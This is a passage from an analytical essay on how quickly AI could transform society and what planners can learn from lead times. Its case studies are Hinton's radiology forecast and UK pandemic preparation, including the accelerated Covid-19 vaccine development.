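People would still think and learn at their old speed while technology accelerated, and many institutions have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

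Less time can also produce different decisions. In the compressed century, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

One response is to leave the hard problems to later, more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than people can, there is little point in expanding the manual search now. But they give several reasons why other decisions cannot wait:

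- **Some dangers come first.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. It would then also control the better AI that might have stopped it.
- **Early rules can last.** The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may negotiate major new agreements around 2027.
- **Some preparations stay slow.** Treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn, and the people in charge when the change begins may have years left in their posts.
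- **Some bargains require ignorance.** Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

The last of these is the weakest, since a winner powerful enough to ignore its promises might do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments would be very hard to make credible. The point about slow preparations is much stronger and fits the lead-time test. AI may shorten the time it takes to design a drug but barely change the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, so a planner should start with the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for recognising an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work.

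### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages: developers create a capability, they build it into a product, users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little for the last. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not replacing it is obvious. Prospect describes two of their AI examples: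 hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often fail in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

Older technologies also took decades to raise productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power did so only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

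Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly American factories electrified. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power, and they reached half only around 1920. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that rise to the spread of these motors.

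In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross describe an even longer delay inside a single company. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, employed operators to connect calls by hand. Inventors developed automatic switching in the 1880s, and the first automatic exchange opened in 1892, but AT&T began large-scale conversion only in 1919 and finished in 1978. It had the money and the engineers, but the operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, so replacing them also meant changing equipment, telephone numbers, billing and customers' habits. Planners who looked only at the national average would have missed how suddenly the change came locally, because each exchange usually switched over on a single night.

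Both cases show that a technology can work for decades before most organisations use it well. They are weaker evidence of how long AI will take, because firms can rent AI without buying motors or new buildings, and capable AI could help with the kind of redesign that AT&T needed scarce engineers to do. As a monopoly, AT&T also faced less pressure to hurry.

AI may also be a different kind of invention. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether it will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one, whereas the microscope helped scientists make further discoveries. If AI mainly resembles a microscope, the history of electric motors is a poor guide to how fast research will go, though it may still help predict how fast factories will use the results. Baily and colleagues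 regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

People have started using AI quickly. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20 percent in three, according to figures from Narayanan and Kapoor that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She argues that a gradual start wouldn't mean AI's effects will continue as those of earlier technologies did.

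Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. Use by the same 40 percent of adults accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also dismiss ChatGPT's rapid early growth, because its first two months were too short for people to change how they worked. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. That example partly counts against them, because use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change to the product removed much of the barrier almost at once.

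The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly predict discoveries and inventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict widespread use. Laboratories could produce a century of new technology in ten years, and the rest of society could still take decades to adopt it. But an industrial explosion would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, as would AI that quickly took over the work of reorganising firms. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

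### The bottleneck calculation

A simple formula shows how much slow steps matter. Let s be the share of a project's original time that AI cannot shorten, and suppose AI makes everything else k times as fast. The total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a share s of the original time cannot be shortened, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however fast everything else goes. Fitting a century of change into a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so at most a tenth of the original time can be fixed in this way. Even if only a twentieth is fixed, everything else must go 19 times as fast.

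The table applies this to two invented but plausible ten-year projects. The drug needs three years of laboratory work, six of human trials and one of regulatory review. The power line needs seven years of planning and permits, including two of legally required consultation, and then three years of construction. Each speed-up assumes that AI does everything else instantly.

| Project | Time that remains | Greatest speed-up |
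|---|---|---|
| Drug, with trials and review unchanged | 7 years | 1.4-fold |
| Drug, with trials halved and review cut to three months | 3.25 years | 3.1-fold |
| Power line, with consultation and construction unchanged | 5 years | 2-fold |
| Power line, with consultation cut to six months and construction halved | 2 years | 5-fold |

Changes to rules and methods speed up drug development more than further gains in intelligence do. Once AI can do the laboratory work instantly, making it a million times smarter saves no more time unless it also finds a way to shorten the trials. It might do so by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, or by finding an early sign of success that regulators will accept. But if regulators want to know whether a drug reduces deaths over five years, the trial has to last at least five years.

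The formula limits how quickly each project finishes, but not how many can run at once. If ten times as many drugs enter trials, ten times as many could emerge seven years later, provided there are enough patients and clinics. But work that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. A century has room for ten successive ten-year drug programmes, each learning from the one before. Even if a programme took only seven years, a decade would have room for just one. Trying to fit a century of medical progress into a decade might therefore produce ten times as many next-generation drugs, but not the drugs that successive programmes would have led to by 2125.

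MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the experiments that remain. In their calculation, they assume that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, and that thinking accounts for 70 percent of research and physical inputs for 30 percent. If that 30 percent were time that nothing could shorten, research could speed up by a factor of 3.3 at most. The truth probably lies between these assumptions and varies by field.

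They also tested a less favourable model, in which extra researchers have less and less to do while they wait for experiments. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede in a footnote that their case is no longer clear under this model.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

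The software explosion is the easiest part of the argument to check now, because AI companies use their own systems for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' measures.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | About 4-fold in spring 2026 | Staff judged their own productivity |
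| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't necessarily better research |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic assessed its own model |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months | It measures spending, and probably began very low |

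These figures strongly suggest that AI is helping, but they do not show that the help is enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more people or chips. They express the condition as a product of three quantities:

r × e × c > 1

The first, r, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so r is 1. The second, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The third, c, is the number of index points that better algorithms add, which they estimate at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point increases research effort by more than about 15 percent (e > 1/6.5).

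They then make a rough estimate of e. In February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's best model gained about 16 points after that. If engineers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9 percent per point. Engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' work is only one input to research, so the true average may be well below 9 percent. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, which an average over the whole period hides. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research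 effort would raise it again. The calculation cannot yet rule a self-sustaining loop in or out, and is useful mainly for identifying what the companies should measure.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether each improvement grows or fades as it passes through successive generations of AI. In that model, AI could enter a self-amplifying phase before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be rapid without any self-amplification. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before therefore does not establish whether that progress is self-amplifying. Ten years at a constant doubled pace would produce 20 years of AI progress at the earlier pace, far short of a century.

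Naam sees a widening gap between AI's performance on real work and AI 2027's projections. This counts against a strong research loop, which one would expect to close the gap. But Naam measures how well AI completes tasks, and a company might still speed up research by running many unreliable agents and keeping only their best results. His evidence therefore casts more doubt on fully automated research than on a modest speed-up.

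Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a real software explosion might remain narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. The bottleneck formula also applies within AI research, where the parts of the work that AI cannot improve would limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. A software company might then have to plan for change many times faster than a hospital would.

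## Radiology: a ten-year AI forecast that can now be checked

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that within five years deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, would be better than these doctors at interpreting medical scans, then added that "it might be ten years". In The New Republic's wording, he also said that there were plenty of radiologists already. Data Skeptic, a podcast on machine learning, quoted both time frames in 2017, but later accounts often mention only the five-year one. The shorter forecast expired in 2021 and the longer one in late 2026.

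The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. Gans separates the prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on how many scans hospitals would want, what else radiologists do, and how long it takes to replace one.

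### What a halt in 2016 would have done

An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one year in general clinical training and four in radiology, often followed by a year of subspecialty training. In the UK, medical school takes five or six years and general training two more. Radiology training then takes an average of 5.8 years, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*.

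No single body could have followed Hinton's advice in either country. American hospitals choose how many training places to offer, up to a maximum that an accrediting body approves. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays much of the cost, but since 1997 Congress has capped the number of places it funds at most hospitals. In the UK, the national health services decide how many places to offer. English hospital trusts must pay half the annual cost of each place, so they sometimes turn places down. Elsewhere in the UK, central bodies pay the full cost.

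Suppose the UK had nevertheless admitted no new radiology trainees from 2017, then seen its mistake when the five years were up and restarted in 2022. Hospitals would have noticed little at first, because doctors already in training would have kept qualifying. The first missing group would have been due to finish in about 2023, and the first group after the restart would finish in about 2028.

By a rough estimate, the halt would have left the UK with about 1,100 fewer consultants (the senior grade) by 2028, equal to a quarter of those now in permanent posts. If 300 doctors a year would have started training (current trainee numbers imply about 370), the halt would have removed 1,500 trainees over five years. About 94 percent of trainees complete the training, and 78 percent of those who finished in 2022 were consultants within three years. Hospitals would also have lost the trainees' own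 work, and trainees now make up 32 percent of the radiology workforce.

### What happened instead

Neither country stopped training radiologists. The table combines figures from the Royal College and AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. AuntMinnie (2026) published the American data on radiologist training, and the site's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices. The pay figures come from an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes.

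| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,129 in 2022 | 1,239 in 2026 |
| Average pay of US radiologists | About $350,000 in 2015 | $520,000 in 2025 |
| Competition for each first-year UK training post | About 4 to 1 in 2013 | 11 to 1 in 2025 |
| Shortfall of UK consultants | 29% in 2024 | 32% in 2025 |
| UK spending on outsourced scans, overtime and temporary cover | £178 million in 2021 | £362 million in 2025 |
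| AI devices the FDA authorises, all specialties | 1.8 a year, 1995–2014 | 331 in 2025 |

American hospitals filled 98 percent of their diagnostic radiology residency places in 2026, although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* reports that fewer people applied than the year before. Mousa found that vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025. Radiologists' pay rise is smaller than it looks, because consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now has more than 400, along with over 250 AI models.

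The writer in The New Republic, a doctor in training who was a college student in 2016, calls Hinton's words consequential and remembers many articles announcing the end of radiology. Such predictions may well have put off individual students, but in 2022 radiology training programmes filled all but one of their 1,129 diagnostic places.

In the UK, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, while the consultant workforce grew by 3.9 percent a year. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 full-time consultants and expects the shortfall to reach 40 percent by 2030. The College represents radiologists, campaigns for more posts and has changed its method over time, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The spending figures are harder to dispute. Hospitals paid more for extra scan reporting in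 2025 than 3,000 more consultants would have cost. Among the doctors who run radiology departments, 79 percent knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages.

AI tools multiplied at the same time. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them for radiology. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries in the September 2026 update of the FDA's list. Hinton was therefore right that developers would find radiology attractive, but he misjudged how much these products would change the need for radiologists.

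### Why good tools did not replace radiologists

Most of the products answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a lung nodule. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work, and would still have to know which question to ask. Authorisation also does not usually show that a tool can work alone. About 96 percent of the devices on the FDA's list went through a process that, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

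Radiologists also do much more than read scans. UK consultants spend 48 percent of their time reporting on images, about a third of it with trainees present. They spend another 16 percent in meetings where specialists discuss patients' treatment, and 10 percent advising other doctors and vetting requests for scans. According to Mousa, American radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis.

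Even in reporting, AI has saved little work so far. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use it, and 58 percent use it to help interpret images. Of that 58 percent, 13 percent say it has reduced their workload, 15 percent say it has increased it, and the rest have noticed no change. One radiologist told the Royal College that AI slows down urgent stroke scans because radiologists have to check every wrong suggestion and explain it in the report. Report-drafting software does better, with 24 percent of its users reporting less work, but only 11 percent of departments have it. These figures are department heads' impressions over a single year, and some of the tools were new, so the true savings may be somewhat larger.

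Rules on liability, regulation and payment slow things down further:

- **Liability.** A radiologist's mistake harms one patient, but a fault in widely used software could harm thousands. Mousa found that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis for this reason.
- **Regulation.** The FDA judges a device as it stands on a particular date, and developers have generally had to apply again after a significant change. Congress loosened this in 2022 by letting manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, but the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI came only in August 2025.
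- **Payment.** Medicare pays doctors a fee for interpreting a scan and seldom pays separately for AI, so a hospital that buys the software often has to recover the cost some other way. In the UK, the Royal College names funding as a significant barrier to adopting it.

Demand for scans also rose. The Royal College attributes this to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines and more cautious doctors. CT scans ordered in English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per person stayed about the same. Hinton now argues that AI makes scans cheaper to read, so hospitals order more of them. That may become true, but it explains little of the growth so far, since most UK departments report no savings from AI.

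### A trial in breast screening

Breast screening suits AI better than most of radiology, because the images are standardised and the question is always the same. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software sent each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

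The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of about 11 cancers among the 53,000 women in each group. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, but the trial tested only whether AI was no more than 20 percent worse. The plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, so AI narrowly met that standard.

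Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups, and radiologists had less reading to do.

This is strong evidence that AI can take over part of the work of reading mammograms. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not show that AI can read them alone, and the design could not have saved more than half of the readings. The first women enrolled in April 2021 and the main result was published in January 2026, so the evidence took almost as long to produce as Hinton had originally given the whole profession.

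### Early or wrong

Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports him saying that he was off by about a factor of three. That would extend his forecast from five years to 15, or to about 2031.

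He went further in a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling the forecast "way early" and saying he had not known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists. He also remembered making the original remark in a hospital lecture, not in public. He may have said it at a hospital as well, but the video shows him on the conference stage.

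The best argument that the forecast was right but early is that general models could let one tool answer many questions instead of one. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the FDA had cleared software that finds several kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and is reportedly one of the first such products for chest X-rays to be cleared.

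Other companies want AI to write the first draft of the whole report. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to a product from Cognita in March 2026 and to one from Aidoc in June. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this status does not permit a company to sell the product. A third developer announced the same status in November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). All three products write drafts, and Cognita and Aidoc say they intend a radiologist to review them.

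The FDA is still working out how to judge generative AI devices. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find none that the agency had authorised. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a possible approach that borrows from how doctors are trained and assessed. The approach would first test a system on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use.

At the end of Hinton's ten years, AI improves some reading of scans and may soon draft many of the reports, but radiologists remain responsible for the result. Hinton never named a test, so whether AI already "does better" depends on the measure used. His revised forecast could still prove right, but the advice to stop training radiologists would have been wrong even then. A doctor who entered UK radiology training in 2017 became a consultant in about 2023 and would have had eight years of work before 2031.

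The choice is harder for someone starting now, who will qualify after that date. The UK needs about 7,200 full-time consultants, by the Royal College's estimate, and has about 4,900, including temporary staff. If AI took over all reporting, which is 48 percent of their work, only about 3,700 would be needed to do the rest of the job, and the shortage would become a surplus of more than 1,000. If the remaining work then grew as fast as complex scans do today, it would absorb the surplus in about five years. The real surplus would probably be smaller, because these figures assume that AI needs no supervision.

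### What planners can take from it

Acting on a confident short-term forecast can do lasting harm when lead times are long. If the health service trains too few radiologists, diagnoses are delayed and the mistake takes about six years to correct. Training too many wastes money and some doctors' careers. Planners could have taken Hinton seriously without relying on his date. They could have maintained the intake, taught trainees to work with AI, and agreed to review the numbers once the time needed to report a scan had measurably fallen. In the UK, it probably has not done so yet.

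The forecast would also have been better if it had started from what radiologists do. Gans and his co-authors took that approach soon afterwards in their book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overriding the machine when necessary. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

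Gans now treats radiology as an early indicator for other jobs. He argues that if a job so exposed to AI is thriving, other workers should worry less. One occupation is too little evidence for that conclusion. Radiologists are licensed doctors, demand for their work is growing quickly, and about half of that work is something other than reading scans. Hinton contrasts radiology with call centres, where he expects AI to take over because cheaper answers won't lead customers to ask many more questions.

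## Pandemic plans and the Covid-19 vaccines

Hinton gave a date for a change that has yet to come, whereas pandemic planners were almost certain that a pandemic would come but could not say when, or which disease would cause it. Covid-19 tested their preparations in 2020. That year, governments and companies deliberately sped up vaccine development, which normally takes ten years or more, and produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year.

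### The UK's influenza plan

Pandemic influenza topped the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). This was a reasonable choice, because influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009, and experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat of its kind. By 2019, people in the UK and abroad widely believed that the UK was among the world's best-prepared countries.

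Heather Hallett, a former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, disagrees. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials described each type of risk with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". In 2019 these scenarios assumed 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and 200 from any other new infectious disease. Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Covid-19 had killed over 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, more than a thousand times as many as in that scenario.

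The influenza scenario was more than large enough, even allowing for the lives that lockdowns and vaccines saved. The greater problem was what the government planned to do. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that gives

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The planners thought they could do little to stop a new virus from spreading, so they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They gave little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or quarantine, and none to when a lockdown might be justified. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He is not a neutral critic, because he had been responsible for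 the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, but a severe influenza pandemic would have exposed the same gap.

The UK already had a system for isolating patients with rare, dangerous infections and tracing their contacts. Hallett argues that planners could have prepared it to expand, but they kept it separate from pandemic planning. Ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy almost at once, and had less than three months between the first reports from Wuhan and the lockdown they announced on 23 March 2020.

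Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Inquiry that it did not have the staff to plan for many different pandemics. This is a serious objection, because even pandemics of the same disease vary in severity. By official counts, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 228,000 people in the UK and the 2009 one killed 457. Hallett accepts that nobody could have prepared fully for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But she rejects the claim that the pandemic was unforeseeable, because two other deadly coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown the danger.

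She wants governments to consider a wider range of scenarios, and to reassess their strategy and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. None of this depends on guessing the next disease. Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, told her that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to take the same approach to AI crises.

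### Preparedness scores and deaths

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, the UK second with 77.9 and the Netherlands third with 75.6. New Zealand came 35th with 54. The average was 40.2, and the three organisations warned that no country was fully prepared.

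The United States and the UK went on to have some of the highest death rates in the rich world, while New Zealand had very few deaths in the first two years. Early studies found the same unexpected pattern across more countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, though the correlation was weak (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match).

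Later work suggests that much of this pattern came from poor comparisons. A country that tests few people records few Covid deaths, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations, for whom the disease is much more dangerous. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier.

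*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* makes the corrections one at a time. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first case differed for each extra 10 percent on the index. The study also accounted for countries' incomes before the pandemic.

| Deaths counted | Difference in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
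| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also corrected for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

After 100 days the fully corrected difference was larger, at 16 percent, and its range excluded zero. In a separate set of scores, from evaluations that countries undergo with outside experts, the ability to detect disease showed the strongest result. Preparedness probably helped, particularly early on, but the estimate depends on how well the researchers reconstructed the number of unrecorded deaths.

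Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with Covid-19 deaths in the UK and the major countries of the European Union. Countries with higher scores had more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55). Mass vaccination began between those dates and may explain part of the reversal.

Even a 10 percent reduction is small compared with the gap between New Zealand and the United States. The index measures what a country is able to do, but its leaders still have to decide to do it.

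### How vaccine development fell from a decade to eleven months

New vaccines can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. A fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was first authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genome |
| 16 March | Moderna's vaccine enters its first human trial |
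| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine is over 90 percent effective |
| 2 December | The UK authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it |

Researchers had finished much of the scientific work before January 2020. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, they identified the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, as the best target for a vaccine. By 2017 they had also found small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus infects a cell, which produces a better immune response.

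Other scientists had spent decades on mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make the spike protein, so developers can design a new vaccine from a virus's genome within days. But injected mRNA used to cause severe inflammation and break down quickly. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change to mRNA that largely avoided the inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny fatty particles to protect the mRNA and carry it into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first medicine to use similar particles. Hallett notes that scientists had first conceived many of the mRNA vaccines as treatments for cancer. The University of Oxford's vaccine instead used a modified chimpanzee cold virus, which its researchers had already tested in people against MERS.

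Urgency and money would not have been enough without this knowledge. HIV, which scientists identified in 1983, has killed more than 40 million people and still has no licensed vaccine.

Developers then overlapped steps they usually take in sequence. A vaccine normally goes through a small safety trial, a larger trial of doses and immune responses, and then a trial with thousands of people to test whether it prevents disease. Companies often pause between trials to analyse results and raise money. In 2020 Moderna began its 30,000-person trial while it was still following volunteers from the earlier ones, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three stages in a single study.

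The large trials still had to wait for people to catch the virus. In the final analysis of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, which enrolled about 43,000 people, 162 of those who received a placebo had developed Covid-19, compared with eight of those who received the vaccine. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about

1 − 8/162 = 95 percent

The trial accumulated cases quickly because the virus was spreading so widely that autumn. With a tenth as many infections, it might have taken years.

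Companies also started production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They normally avoid this because most candidates fail, but governments agreed to bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. Operation Warp Speed began with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by October 2020. The table lists the main sums the US government announced that year for developing, making and buying vaccines.

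| Vaccine | US commitment in 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | Never |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | Up to $1.2 billion | Never |

These contracts shared the risk differently. Pfizer took no American money for development, and the United States promised to pay for its doses only if regulators authorised the vaccine. That promise still removed the risk of having no buyer. BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government.

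The UK secured access to seven vaccines and had used four of them by September 2022, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. In late 2020 the government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on buying, making and distributing vaccines. Backing several reduced the risk that all of them would fail. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of ending up with none would be 70 percent with one vaccine and about 8 percent (0.7⁷) with seven. The real chances were not independent, because nearly all the developers had chosen the same protein as their target.

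Finally, regulators examined the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, then used emergency powers to authorize the vaccines. They still required large trials, and the US regulator also asked for at least two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the volunteers. Nobody could yet know how long protection would last, and full US approval of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine came only in August 2021. Hallett found that the testing was rigorous, although the vaccines harmed a small minority of people, whom she thinks the UK should compensate better.

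Production took longer to speed up. Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

### What was ready and what governments improvised

Governments and charities had prepared some of this stock deliberately. They founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines against epidemic diseases, and in January 2020 it was among the first to fund Covid-19 vaccines. The UK had a network of vaccine experts and a strong system for running clinical trials. American law had allowed emergency authorisation since 2004. Other parts, such as the mRNA work on cancer, just happened to be useful.

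Governments improvised most of the organisation. Patrick Vallance, the UK's chief scientific adviser, was discussing mRNA vaccines with researchers and companies before the end of January 2020, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). But Kate Bingham, who later led the Vaccine Taskforce he proposed, told the Inquiry that it began that spring as a small team of civil servants who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry. The government then recruited outside experts, including Bingham. The United States did not announce Operation Warp Speed until four months after the genome appeared.

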